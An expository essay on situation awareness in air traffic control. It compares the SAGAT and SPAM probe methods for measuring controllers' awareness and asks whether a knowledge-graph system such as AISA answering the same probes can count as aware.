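# Testing a machine's situation awareness with questions designed for people

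## Situation awareness and machine knowledge bases

Situation awareness is a person's up-to-date knowledge of a changing situation in which they have a job to do. Pilots and air traffic controllers both need it. The term is used in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. Researchers in that field often measure situation awareness by asking the pilot or controller questions about the situation, using methods such as SAGAT and SPAM, and checking the answers against what was really happening. Radišić, Andraši and colleagues (2020), in *The Proposal of a Concept of Artificial Situational Awareness in ATC*, suggested testing software in the same way. They wanted a program that follows air traffic alongside the controllers, and they needed a way to tell whether it had anything comparable to a controller's understanding of the traffic.

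Most work on situation awareness starts from a three-level definition that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995. Level 1 is "perception of the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". The elements are whatever matters for the task. For an air traffic controller, they include the position, height and speed of each aircraft, but not the colour of its tail. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) calls the three-level model well accepted, but also describes rival accounts that place awareness in teams or whole systems.

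### The terms of air traffic control

*Air Traffic Management* (2016), the procedures manual of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives air traffic control two purposes, to prevent collisions and to keep traffic moving in good order. One controller, or more often a pair, manages each sector, a block of airspace with fixed boundaries. In a pair, the executive controller talks to the pilots, and the planning controller arranges with the controllers of neighbouring sectors how traffic will enter and leave.

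A clearance is the controller's permission for an aircraft to proceed on stated conditions, for example to climb to a certain height and fly straight to a certain point. At cruising height, controllers express height as a flight level, which is a surface of constant air pressure relative to a standard value of 1,013.2 hectopascals. Crews all set their altimeters to that value, and the flight level is the reading in hundreds of feet, so flight level 350 is 35,000 feet on the altimeter. The true height of a flight level varies with the weather, but by much the same amount for all nearby aircraft, so the difference between two aircraft's flight levels still indicates their vertical separation.

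A separation minimum is the smallest horizontal or vertical distance that a controller may allow between two aircraft. *Creating an ATC knowledge graph in support of the artificial situational awareness* (Schrefl, Neumayr and colleagues, 2022) uses minima of 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. According to SKYbrary's *Loss of Separation* (2025), aircraft lose separation only when they infringe both minima at once, so one airliner may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them.

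The minimum vertical separation between aircraft depends on where they are. Airservices Australia's *Separation standards* gives the minimum for airliners as 1,000 feet up to 29,000 feet and 2,000 feet above that, except in airspace under reduced vertical separation. SKYbrary's *Reduced Vertical Separation Minima (RVSM)* (2025) gives the minimum in that airspace as 1,000 feet from flight level 290 up to flight level 410. Somebody has to write such exceptions into a program, whereas a controller remembers them without effort.

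A conflict is a pair of flights whose expected paths might bring them closer than the separation minima. The controller can still prevent it from becoming a loss of separation, in which the flights have already come closer than the minima.

### Two aircraft and three levels

Suppose flight A is heading east and flight B is heading north, both at flight level 350 and 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. Their routes cross at a point P, 40 miles ahead of A and 44 miles ahead of B.

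Noticing that the two labels on the screen both read 350 is perception. Seeing that the routes cross at P, and that the vertical minimum offers no protection there, is comprehension. Projection means foreseeing when the two will be too close. After *t* minutes A is 40 − 8*t* miles short of P and B is 44 − 8*t* miles short of it, and because the tracks meet at a right angle the distance between the aircraft is

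$$d(t)=\sqrt{(40-8t)^2+(44-8t)^2}$$

The distance between the two flights drops below 5 miles after about 4.9 minutes and reaches its minimum, 2.8 miles, after five and a quarter. Controllers judge this from the display and their experience of thousands of crossings, without doing the algebra. But a full answer at level 3 would still be that these two flights will come within 5 miles of each other in a little under five minutes unless somebody acts.

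A controller can succeed at one level and fail at another. They may read both labels correctly but overlook that the routes cross. Or suppose that B already has a clearance to descend and will be level at 330 well before it reaches P. The two labels are unchanged, but their meaning is different because the aircraft will be 2,000 feet apart vertically at the crossing. A controller who has forgotten the clearance perceives the traffic correctly but predicts a conflict that will not occur.

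### State and process

Endsley reserves "situation awareness" for a person's state of knowledge at a given moment, and she calls the activity that produces it "situation assessment". An air traffic controller is doing situation assessment when she scans the screen, listens to the radio and compares flight plans, and her situation awareness at 11:58 is what she knows at that time.

Researchers can study situation awareness as a state by asking questions, or as a process by using eye trackers, which record where a person looked and for how long. Nguyen and colleagues point out that inferring the state from the process can go wrong, because people sometimes look at something without taking it in.

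A person's situation awareness can also be wrong without the person noticing. Nguyen and colleagues describe pilots whose picture of the situation has begun to drift from reality. Such a pilot keeps fitting new events into the faulty picture until one does not fit, and by then there may be too little time to build a better picture. This is a good reason to score answers against the ground truth, the actual state of the situation as recorded independently of the person, instead of asking people how aware they feel.

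### How a knowledge graph holds the same situation

Controllers' workload limits how many aircraft a sector can take, so there has long been interest in giving part of their job to software. Radišić and colleagues argue for first giving the software a picture of the traffic that it shares with the controllers, instead of automating isolated tasks one at a time. The software would then reach the same conclusions as the controllers and be able to explain them. The European research project AISA took up this idea, and Schrefl and colleagues describe the knowledge base it built for en-route traffic, the cruising part of flights.

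A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules from which a system answers queries. AISA's is a knowledge graph, which means that it holds facts as objects with named relations between them. The unit is a statement in three parts. For the two aircraft above, some of the statements would look like this:

| Subject | Relation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight A | has flight level | 350 |
| Flight A | passes over | point P |
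| Flight B | has flight level | 350 |
| Flight B | passes over | point P |

AISA writes such statements in RDF, a standard format for this kind of data. A schema defines the vocabulary, for example that there is a class of flights and that a flight has a callsign and a flight level. A separate set of constraints catches malformed entries, such as a flight level entered as text instead of a number. The researchers took much of the vocabulary from two existing standards for exchanging aeronautical and flight data, which saved them a great deal of work. They then interviewed controllers and watched them work, and found that the standards omit areas such as tactical procedures, the performance of each aircraft type and the agreements between neighbouring control units. These gaps matter because a query can retrieve only what somebody has encoded. Schrefl and colleagues concede that one could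 extend the graph forever and still fall short of a controller's mental model.

Stored statements about traffic go out of date as aircraft move, so AISA makes a new graph for each chosen moment. The snapshots are 5 to 60 seconds apart, with shorter gaps when aircraft are changing course or something unusual is happening. Each snapshot reuses the coordinates of fixed points but needs new values for aircraft positions and flight levels.

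**Rules** add statements that nobody entered. A simple one for the crossing aircraft might be

$$\text{level}(x,l)\wedge\text{level}(y,l)\wedge\text{over}(x,p)\wedge\text{over}(y,p)\wedge x\neq y\;\rightarrow\;\text{crossesLevel}(x,y)$$

In words, the rule is that if *x* and *y* are different flights at the same flight level *l*, and both pass over the same point *p*, then *x* and *y* have crossing routes at one level. The reasoning engine, which is the program that applies rules to stored facts, looks for flights that fit the left-hand side, finds A and B, and derives the statement on the right. AISA's rules, written in the programming languages Prolog and Java, encode what controllers know about the procedures in a particular airspace. The rule here is much cruder than a usable one. It misses flights that are 500 feet apart, and because it ignores time, it would pair A with a flight that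 crosses P half an hour later.

A **query** is a statement with a blank in it, and the answer is everything in the graph that fills the blank. "Flight B has flight level …" returns 350, a stored fact. "Flight A crosses at one level with …" returns flight B, an answer the reasoning engine had to derive. The answer alone doesn't show whether it was stored or derived. Radišić and colleagues distinguish inference that fills gaps in the store from a query that somebody runs to settle a specific question. They propose running queries repeatedly at short intervals so that the program monitors the traffic. Most of AISA's queries automate the monitoring that controllers now do by eye.

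For two aircraft in straight flight at constant speed, the formula above would be enough for prediction, and one could write it into a rule. But real flights climb, turn and meet wind. Schrefl and colleagues say that prediction is not a strength of knowledge graphs, so AISA trained three machine-learning modules on traffic and airspace data: one predicts trajectories, one detects conflicts and one estimates traffic complexity. Their outputs go into the graph next to the observed facts, but they are still predictions and may be wrong. If the conflict module picks out A and B, the graph gains an entry for the pair, named from their callsigns, and a query retrieves it in the same way as a flight level.

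Schrefl and colleagues assign each of the three levels to a different part of the machine: perception to the sensors, comprehension to the graph, and projection to the learned modules. The distinction between state and process also carries over fairly well. The state is the contents of the graph for 11:58, and the process is converting sensor data, running rules and producing the modules' output. The term "artificial situation awareness" refers to Endsley's three abilities when people ascribe them to a machine, and does not imply that the machine is conscious.

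### A second meaning of the phrase

AI safety researchers use "situational awareness" differently, to mean what a language model knows about itself and its circumstances, such as which model it is and whether it is being trained, tested or used by the public. Self-locating knowledge is the better name for this, and from here on "situation awareness" always has Endsley's sense.

Situation awareness is easy to confuse with self-awareness. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on language models, adopts Endsley's definition and limits situational knowledge to information that is not tied to any single agent. But the first ability it lists for testing language models is telling training, evaluation and deployment apart, which is surely information about the model's own position. The review's ratings show how far the two kinds of awareness can differ, with autonomous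 vehicles given a high mark for situational awareness and none for self-awareness. A program could track aircraft A and B without error and contain no description of itself. AISA's graph does hold a few facts about its own modules, such as how well they perform, but the answer to a question about B's flight level does not depend on them.

### The same answer from a person and a database

Control-room software has held the position and flight level of every aircraft for decades. Radišić and colleagues nonetheless describe current systems as unaware of the traffic situation, so they must mean more by awareness than having the data. Yet they propose to test their own system by querying it for the same information that researchers ask controllers for.

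When asked which aircraft is going to be a problem for flight A, a controller says flight B, in about five minutes. The corresponding query to the graph returns flight B and 4.9 minutes. Human factors researchers count the controller's reply as evidence that she is aware of the situation. Is the same answer from a database also evidence of awareness?

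## How SAGAT and SPAM measure awareness in people

When an air traffic controller says that flight B will be a problem in about five minutes, her answer is good evidence of awareness only if she had some grasp of the situation before she was asked. She might have guessed, or the question might have made her look. SAGAT and SPAM, the two best-known procedures for asking such questions, deal with these possibilities in different ways.

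Both methods use questions, called probes, and researchers score the answers against the actual situation. In SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique), the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the displays, so the controller has to answer from memory. In SPAM (Situation Present Assessment Method), the traffic keeps moving and the displays stay on, and the main measure is how long the controller takes to answer.

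### Deciding what to ask

Researchers must first work out what a competent operator needs to know, usually through a goal-directed task analysis. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes how analysts build a hierarchy from interviews with people who know the job. The operator's goals are at the top, followed by the decisions each goal requires and then the information each decision depends on, sorted into Endsley's three levels. Endsley and Rodgers (1994) did this for en-route controllers in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*.

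One goal of an en-route controller is to keep aircraft apart, and one decision under that goal is whether flight A or flight B needs a new clearance. For these two aircraft, the analysis might lead to questions like the following:

| Level | What the controller needs to know | Possible question | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | The height of each flight | What is flight B's flight level? | 350 |
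| Comprehension | Which routes cross at one level | Which flight will cross flight A's route at the same level? | Flight B |
| Projection | How close the flights will come | If nobody acts, will A and B come within 5 miles of each other in the next six minutes? | Yes |

Researchers also use the task analysis to exclude irrelevant questions. A question about the colour of B's tail would lower a controller's score for ignoring something she was right to ignore. Green and colleagues warn that a task analysis takes a lot of time. In *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, Moens, Lydon and colleagues add that the questions are harder to reuse than the items of a general rating scale.

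### Freezing the simulation

Mica Endsley developed SAGAT, and Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson (2003) trace it to her three-level model in *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) used it in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (this Endsley is Tristan, not Mica). They predicted people's situation awareness from brain activity, eye movements, heart rate and similar signals, and needed a direct measurement to compare the predictions with.

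Smith and colleagues gave 31 participants a set of simplified cockpit tasks that NASA designed for people who are not pilots. Participants watched dials and warning lights, took over with a joystick when the autopilot failed, changed radio frequencies on request and pumped fuel between tanks. The researchers wrote a bank of 91 yes-or-no questions based on a task analysis of these jobs.

The simulation ran for 24 minutes and stopped twelve times. The gaps between stops varied at random from one and a half to two and a half minutes, so participants could not prepare for a stop. At each stop, the displays went blank and participants answered 18 questions picked at random from the bank, six for each level, earning money for every correct answer. On the fuel system, for example, a perception question might be whether a certain pump was on. A comprehension question might be whether the fuel in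 a certain tank was rising or falling, which participants could answer only if they knew the state of every pump connected to the tank and how the pumps worked together. A projection question might be whether the tank would fall below its lower limit within 30 seconds.

The score is the share of correct answers, either overall or for each level. With yes-or-no questions, luck has a large effect on it. Someone who guessed throughout would get 9 out of 18 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{18}/2\approx 2.1$. On the six questions for a single level, a guesser would get at least five right with probability

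$$\frac{6+1}{2^6}=\frac{7}{64}\approx 11\%$$

Researchers can't conclude much about one level from one freeze, so they need many freezes or many participants. This noise may partly explain why Smith and colleagues' sensors predicted the total score better than the score for any single level.

For perception questions, the simulator's records supply the correct answers. Questions about higher levels of awareness often need a human judge. According to a description of the method, *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, an experienced observer makes a judgement at each stop, which should match what a person with perfect knowledge of the situation would think. Projection questions are further complicated because the controller may prevent the event she predicted. If she correctly predicts that A and B will come too close, then turns B away after the restart, the event never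 happens, although her answer was right. Scorers therefore have to work out what would have followed from the frozen situation.

### Asking while the traffic moves

The psychologist Frank Durso and his colleagues developed SPAM in the 1990s. They thought controllers would find it disruptive to lose sight of their radar screens and would distrust any method that required it. Their procedure uses the telephone already at each controller's desk. *Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM)* describes the steps: the phone rings, the controller picks it up when she can, the experimenter reads a question and starts a timer, and the timer stops when she answers. Meanwhile, the simulation continues and she can look at anything she normally would.

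The questions usually ask for a comparison, such as which of two flights is lower, rather than a single value. Durso's group assumed that controllers do not memorise each aircraft's data, since the screen and paper flight strips show it. A suitable question about the crossing aircraft would be "Which will reach point P first?" The answer is A, which is 4 miles nearer.

People answer most questions correctly when they can see the screen. In *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026), even students with no experience of air traffic control got about 87% right. Accuracy therefore does little to distinguish good awareness from poor, so researchers compare how quickly people answer correctly. A controller who has been following A and B knows which is nearer to P, or where to check, while one who has lost track of them has to search the screen first.

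Researchers score two delays separately in SPAM. The time between the first ring and picking up the phone mostly reflects how busy the controller is. The time between the end of the question and the answer is supposed to reflect her awareness. Suppose one controller is talking to a pilot and picks up after 12 seconds, then answers in 2. Another picks up after 3 seconds and takes 9 to answer. The totals are 14 and 12 seconds, so adding the delays would rank the second controller as more aware, although she needed much longer to find the answer.

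In practice, SPAM doesn't cleanly separate workload from awareness. In the experiment with students, participants who rated their workload higher also took longer to answer the questions after picking up the phone. Moens and colleagues report the same concern from other research. They also report that SPAM may miss the busy moments when awareness is most likely to suffer, because controllers can leave the phone ringing until things calm down.

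### Memory and the screen

SAGAT and SPAM rest on different assumptions about what a controller must keep in her head. With SAGAT, she gets credit only for what she can remember when the screen goes blank. Durso and colleagues argued in 1998 that awareness can also consist in knowing where to find something. For example, a controller doesn't need to remember a flight's call sign if she can find it immediately when she has to speak to the crew. On this view, blanking the screen removes part of what she normally uses to keep track of the traffic.

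Chiappe, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating probe techniques and a situated theory of situation awareness*, tested a version of this idea, the "situated" theory that operators leave specific and low-priority information on the display to save the effort of remembering it. In two air traffic control experiments, they varied whether the scenario paused during the questions and, separately, whether the radar display stayed visible. Blanking the display made people worse at answering questions about specific information but not questions about the general situation. In a third experiment, they tracked participants' eyes with the display on and the traffic moving. Participants were more likely to look at the radar for specific and low-priority questions than for general and high-priority ones.

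These results support Durso's argument, at least for details. If a controller cannot give B's exact speed from memory, she may have lost track of B, or she may have relied on the label that shows the speed. A SAGAT score does not distinguish the two cases. The problem is smaller for a question bank that focuses on important relations between aircraft, because controllers seem to keep those in memory.

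Another objection, which Nguyen and colleagues list among the doubts about freeze methods, is that SAGAT is simply a memory test. The evidence favours SAGAT. Endsley published two studies of the method in 1995 and found that the limits of human memory did not undermine the answers. Moens and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, that found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly. So people with better memories do not seem to have a general advantage. But this does not count against the situated theory, which is about what people choose to remember rather than how much they can.

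### Whether the questions disturb the work

Critics of SAGAT expected it to be intrusive, meaning that taking the measure would change what people do or know. Sarter and Woods wrote in 1995 that halting a simulation is "likely to disturb the very phenomena the investigator wishes to observe". In studies from the same year, however, Endsley found that the interruptions did not affect participants' normal behavior during the trial.

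Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT and SPAM across the published research. According to Moens and colleagues, the review found that SPAM had a negative effect on performance or workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked, and SAGAT in none of 11. If the methods were equally intrusive, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 40 times. Still, some of the 11 SAGAT studies may have been too small to detect a disturbance, and Moens and colleagues also mention a construction study in which SPAM was less intrusive than SAGAT.

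Endsley invented SAGAT, and *Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control* (Endsley, Stein and colleagues, 2000) lists her affiliation as the firm SA Technologies, so she is not a neutral judge of the two methods. The review by Moens and colleagues is independent of her, but it takes many of its figures on the methods from her meta-analyses, so its agreement with her is not separate evidence. Experiments by Chiappe and colleagues also found that techniques with a pause were the least intrusive on workload and performance. These experiments are better support for her view because Chiappe and colleagues hold a theory much closer to Durso's than to hers.

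*Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* reports the clearest recent case of SPAM interfering with the task. The researchers trained 50 psychology students on an air traffic control simulator and had them manage a sector with four main routes and five conflicts built into the traffic. Each student worked through two 16-minute scenarios. In the first, four of the five groups got a phone call every two minutes with three yes-or-no questions. One group got only perception questions, one only comprehension, one only projection, and one a mixture. The fifth group was the control and got no calls.

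The control group had the fewest losses of separation in that first scenario, and the projection group had the most. Projection questions also took the longest to answer. Answering questions probably competed with controlling traffic, since a student working out where two aircraft will be in four minutes is not watching the others. Within each call, the third question took longer to answer than the first two, and students got it wrong more often than the first.

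In the second scenario, every group got the mixed questions, and the groups no longer differed significantly in losses of separation. The projection group still took longer to answer than some of the others, which suggests that its members still checked carefully out of habit. Otherwise the first round of questions had little lasting effect. The researchers concluded that SPAM is a poor way to train awareness but an acceptable way to measure it while people work.

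That conclusion seems a bit generous. In a simulation, researchers can accept some interference if everyone they compare gets the same questions, but SPAM's supporters also recommend it for live operations, where a distracted controller could put aircraft at risk. But the participants were beginners, and professionals would probably find it easier to take a call. The researchers cite two earlier experiments that took account of expertise or level of automation and found no interference. They also cite Bacon and Strybel, who tested in 2013 whether a question about an upcoming event alerts people to it and found no consistent sign that it does.

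### Whether the scores pick up differences

A useful measure should also give different scores when people's awareness differs. Endsley's meta-analysis calls this sensitivity and defines it as the share of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had predicted, for example between two levels of automation. Moens and colleagues report a sensitivity of 85.5% for SAGAT across 152 studies, and 64% for SPAM. Some of the SAGAT studies departed from the procedure by asking questions only at the end, combining all the answers or freezing the simulation just once or twice. Sensitivity was 94% among the 64 studies that used the method as Endsley intended, which implies about 80% for the rest.

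These percentages depend on the predictions being correct. If a new display does nothing for awareness, a study that finds no difference is correct, but it still counts against the measure. Most SAGAT and SPAM studies also used different people and tasks, so part of the gap between the methods may come from the studies themselves. Chiappe and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the methods on the same task. In their second experiment, they varied the share of aircraft carrying newer automation tools, and every technique detected the resulting differences in awareness equally well. This is only one experiment, but such a direct comparison deserves a lot of weight on the narrow question of which method is more sensitive.

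Scores from both methods also predict how well people do their jobs. Strybel, Vu and colleagues measured pilots' situation awareness during a simulated approach to Dallas/Fort Worth airport, in which the pilots had to manage their own distance from other traffic. SAGAT's main score, the accuracy of the answers, predicted how much a pilot's airspeed varied, and so did SPAM's main score, the response time, as one would expect if both scores capture something relevant to flying.

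There is much less evidence on reliability, meaning whether a measure gives consistent results. A common statistic, Cronbach's alpha, is close to 1 when people who do well on some questions also do well on the others, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. Moens and colleagues cite a study of nursing students in which the values for SAGAT ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Low values aren't necessarily a fault, because a controller can know everything about one topic and nothing about another, but they mean that a total score may hide a lot of variation between topics. Moens and colleagues found no reliability evidence for SPAM. They advise treating SAGAT as the best current practice and using other methods where it does not fit. That is reasonable for simulators, where an experimenter can stop the traffic.

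### Asking people how aware they feel

Having people rate themselves after the task takes much less work. The most popular scale for this is SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. Green and colleagues describe its three parts: how well the operator understood the situation, how much attention the situation demanded, and how much attention the operator had available. A researcher can use the same scale for a pilot or a surgeon without doing a task analysis or interrupting the work.

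But this procedure doesn't check ratings against ground truth, so a controller who never noticed that A and B were converging may still give herself the highest rating. Success also affects the ratings, because people who do a task well tend to conclude that they must have been aware. Most of the studies reviewed by Moens and colleagues found no significant correlation between SART and either SAGAT or SPAM, while SART did correlate with a standard workload scale. In one study that used a questionnaire to record both the accuracy of people's answers and their confidence in them, people with higher SART ratings were more confident, but their answers were less accurate.

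So a self-rating mainly records confidence and effort. It can't replace questions with right and wrong answers, but it can be useful. For example, a researcher could identify a dangerously overconfident controller by comparing her self-rating with her SAGAT score. Green and colleagues also note that SART predicts mission performance, though weakly.

### Good results with a poor score

Researchers can also infer awareness from how well people do the job, without asking them questions. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) had air traffic control instructors handle simulated traffic. Besides using SART, SAGAT and SPAM, they planted errors in the scenarios and checked whether the instructors detected them. This is a fairly direct test of awareness, since an instructor has to know something about the traffic to notice the error. General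 results, such as how many aircraft get through safely, are a much less direct measure.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate link between awareness and task performance. Green and colleagues call the link probabilistic, meaning that better awareness makes a good result more likely but does not guarantee it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that skill can make up for poor awareness, and a novice may know exactly what is about to happen and still handle it badly. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance in sport, where strength and speed also matter.

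Automation can widen the gap between results and understanding. Green and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Endsley in which operators understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. The results may look fine while the automation works, and the operator's poor understanding shows only when she has to take over. Luck can also hide poor understanding. If aircraft B already has a clearance to descend, it will pass safely below aircraft A whether or not the controller noticed that their routes cross.

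## Whether correct answers are evidence of awareness

Human factors researchers accept a controller's correct answers as evidence of awareness because they have a view about what produces such answers. Anyone who wants to treat a machine's answers in the same way needs an argument like this one:

1. The system answers probes about the traffic correctly at all three of Endsley's levels.
2. When a controller does this, the best explanation is that she has an up-to-date model of the traffic, which guides her actions.
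3. The best explanation of the system's answers is the same.
4. Anything that has such a model is aware of the situation.
5. So the system is aware of the situation.

Premise 4 seems too obvious to state when the subject is a person, but it is the premise researchers dispute most when the subject is a machine, because it concerns what counts as awareness.

Premise 1 depends on who chose the questions. Builders who write their own can leave out whatever their program cannot answer, so somebody else should do the task analysis. It also matters whether the machine's parts use one another's results, more than whether a single part gives all the answers. One might object that AISA divides the three levels between different parts, but a controller's brain has specialised parts too.

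### The charge of circularity

The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that explanations in terms of situation awareness can be circular. Suppose a controller lets two flights come within 5 miles of each other. We say she did this because she had lost situation awareness, and we infer that she had lost it from the fact that she let the flights get that close. If "awareness" is only another name for a good result, it can't explain anything, and premise 2 fails.

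Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized folk models for replacing one label with another instead of breaking a phenomenon into parts that researchers can measure. Such models are hard to refute, and people soon apply them to cases they were never meant for. Applying situation awareness, a concept made for pilots, to a database looks like a good example.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concept of situation awareness. They argued that researchers can measure it and that it differs from attention, memory, workload, decision making and performance.

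Answers to probes seem to be evidence of awareness, separate from performance. If an experimenter freezes the simulation at 11:58 and the controller cannot say which flight will be a problem for A, the experimenter has evidence of poor awareness about five minutes before anything goes wrong. The score can also differ from the result, as when luck saves a controller who overlooked a crossing, so the two are not the same thing. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites 47 studies, collected by Endsley, in which awareness predicted performance, but this count is hard to interpret without the number of studies that looked for a link and found none.

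The circular reasoning Flach described is a bigger problem in accident investigation. Investigators rarely have a crew's answers to probes from the minutes before a crash, so if they write that the crew "lost situation awareness", they are usually inferring it from the crash they are trying to explain.

The objection that this stretches the concept of situation awareness is harder to dismiss. There is evidence that people's probe scores predict how well they do the job. Researchers would have to show this separately for machines, because a program can contain the right answer without being able to act on it.

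Dekker, Hummerdal and Smith (2010), in *Situation awareness*, raise a more philosophical worry about three assumptions, which they call objectivism, normativism and elementarism. Roughly, these are that there is one true situation to compare a mind with, that somebody can specify what the mind ought to contain, and that awareness is made up of separate elements. A scored probe relies on all three. The third assumption is less of a problem for a machine than for a person, because AISA's graph consists of separate statements, while nobody knows whether a controller's picture of the traffic does.

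### Answers from a giant table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would converse sensibly without any intelligence of its own. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation up to a certain length, such as an hour. Each time the tester types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass an hour of questioning, but the only intelligence its answers showed would be the programmers'.

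A program could answer from a table that listed every possible traffic situation with the answers to every probe. Given the current positions of flights A and B, it would find the matching row and print "flight B, in 4.9 minutes" without working anything out. Its answers would be as good as a controller's, but it would be false to explain them by saying that the program had a model of the traffic.

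Nobody could build the full table. Take ten aircraft in a sector 100 miles square, and record each position to the nearest mile, each heading to the nearest ten degrees and each height as one of 40 flight levels. The number of situations is

$$(100\times100\times36\times40)^{10}\approx 4\times10^{71}$$

The Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms, too few to store an entry for every possible traffic situation. A real system that copes with any traffic it meets must therefore use a method that needs less storage than looking up whole situations, and some kind of model is a reasonable guess.

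This reply doesn't refute Block, whose point was about what intelligence is. If the table is even conceivable, giving correct answers is not the same as being aware, and the answers are at best evidence of awareness. The strength of that evidence depends on the test. Twenty recorded scenarios with 18 questions each need only 360 stored answers. With newly generated traffic, even an impossibly large table that covered half of all situations would include all twenty situations in a random test only about once in a million tries.

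New traffic is also useful for testing whether an AISA module trained on past flights has learned something general about how aircraft converge or does well only on traffic that resembles its training data.

Software can be checked more directly, by changing one stored fact and seeing whether related answers change. Suppose an engineer changes only B's flight level, from 350 to 330. In a knowledge graph with the crossing rule described earlier, the reasoning engine should no longer derive that A and B cross at the same level. Block's table stores each answer separately, so if the engineer changes the entry for B's height, the table will still give B as the flight that crosses A's route at the same level.

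The edit could also show which parts of a real system don't update together. After the rule had dropped the crossing, a warning about A and B from AISA's conflict module would presumably remain in the graph until the module ran again.

### Three accounts of what can be aware

Suppose, then, that a system does have an up-to-date model and uses it. Whether that is enough for awareness depends on the theory.

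The cognitive tradition treats situation awareness as a state of a human mind. On a strict reading, a machine can only hold information that helps a person reach that state. For example, a label reading 350 means something to an air traffic controller, but not to the screen, because she has two aircraft to keep apart. Kip Smith and Peter Hancock went further in 1995 and called situation awareness "adaptive, externally directed consciousness", which would rule out any machine that is not conscious.

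In practice, researchers in this tradition are less strict than its definitions. According to the software firm VIStology, Endsley and the firm's president, Mieczyslaw Kokar, argued in an article that a person's mental model and a computer's model are both types of cognitive model. The National Academies expect that AI systems working in teams with people will need their own awareness of the world, themselves and their teammates.

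Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) take a stricter view in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*. They hold that autonomous systems cannot share situation awareness with people, for three reasons. The systems lack requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to match what the environment may do. They cannot reason about what would happen if things were different. And they have no feedback loop that works like pain or pleasure.

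The claim about "what if" reasoning is too sweeping for simple cases. VIStology's SAWA system let a user add a hypothetical fact, query the result, and then withdraw the fact along with everything the program had deduced from it. A similar program could work out whether A and B would still cross at one level if B descended to 330. This is much simpler than imagining an unfamiliar emergency, but it is still a form of "what if" reasoning. Besides, sharing awareness with a person is a more demanding condition for a machine than being aware of the traffic.

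**Distributed situation awareness** is the view that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and devices, with each part holding some of it. In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues illustrate it with a fire crew. A handheld analyser senses toxic gas, compares the level with a threshold and indicates a hazard. The firefighter carrying it reads the meter and decides to get out. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway and orders the crew back to their vehicles. Stanton and colleagues describe the analyser's part in terms of perception, comprehension and projection, as they do for the two people.

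Their claim is fairly weak, since it gives devices some awareness "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually-relevant information". They also allow that the analyser might only perceive, while the firefighter comprehends and the commander projects. On that reading, the analyser does one part of the job and does not have complete awareness of its own.

Their case study was set in the simulated operations room of a Royal Navy frigate. They interviewed an expert and turned the expert's account into networks of subject, relation and object, much like the statements in AISA's graph. These networks can show what knowledge the ship's crew and equipment need between them, but because the knowledge came from a person, they are not evidence that the ship's computers were aware of anything.

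The account is more convincing as a guide to design. Salmon, in *Human Performance in the Spotlight*, says the idea of machines with situation awareness was controversial at first but has become highly relevant as AI has spread. He wants designers to ask what information the automation needs and what it needs to pass on. He also argues that no individual can lose a system's awareness alone, because no individual ever held all of it. This gives accident investigators a good alternative to looking for the one person who "lost" it.

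Each camp has judged its own theory the best. *Is situation awareness all in the mind*, by Stanton's group, concludes that the distributed view gives the most comprehensive explanation. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, compares her model with newer rivals and attributes the criticisms of it to misunderstanding. A later review by Stanton's group, *State-of-Science*, recommends matching the model to the problem. That is sensible advice for choosing a method, but it doesn't settle whether the gas analyser is aware.

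**The inferential view** comes from Kokar and his colleagues Christopher Matheus and Kenneth Baclawski. A research report, VIStology (2009), describes a subject as aware if it can both observe things and draw conclusions from what it observes. Its example is a baseball spectator who has never learned the rules. He can see every player and the ball, but he doesn't know what is going on because he lacks the background knowledge to interpret what he sees.

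The conclusions that matter are mostly about relations between things. In mathematics, a relation such as "crosses at one level" is a set of pairs, and there are two ways to specify it. One is to list the pairs. The other is to give a condition *P* that a pair must satisfy:

$$R=\{(a,b)\mid P(a,b)\}$$

Block's table contains only the pairs that somebody put in it, whereas a reasoning engine can use a condition that also covers flights nobody had heard of when they wrote it, provided that the system can work out whether the condition holds. Since the number of possible relations is practically unlimited, the system also needs a goal to determine which ones to work out. For air traffic control, the goal is to keep aircraft apart.

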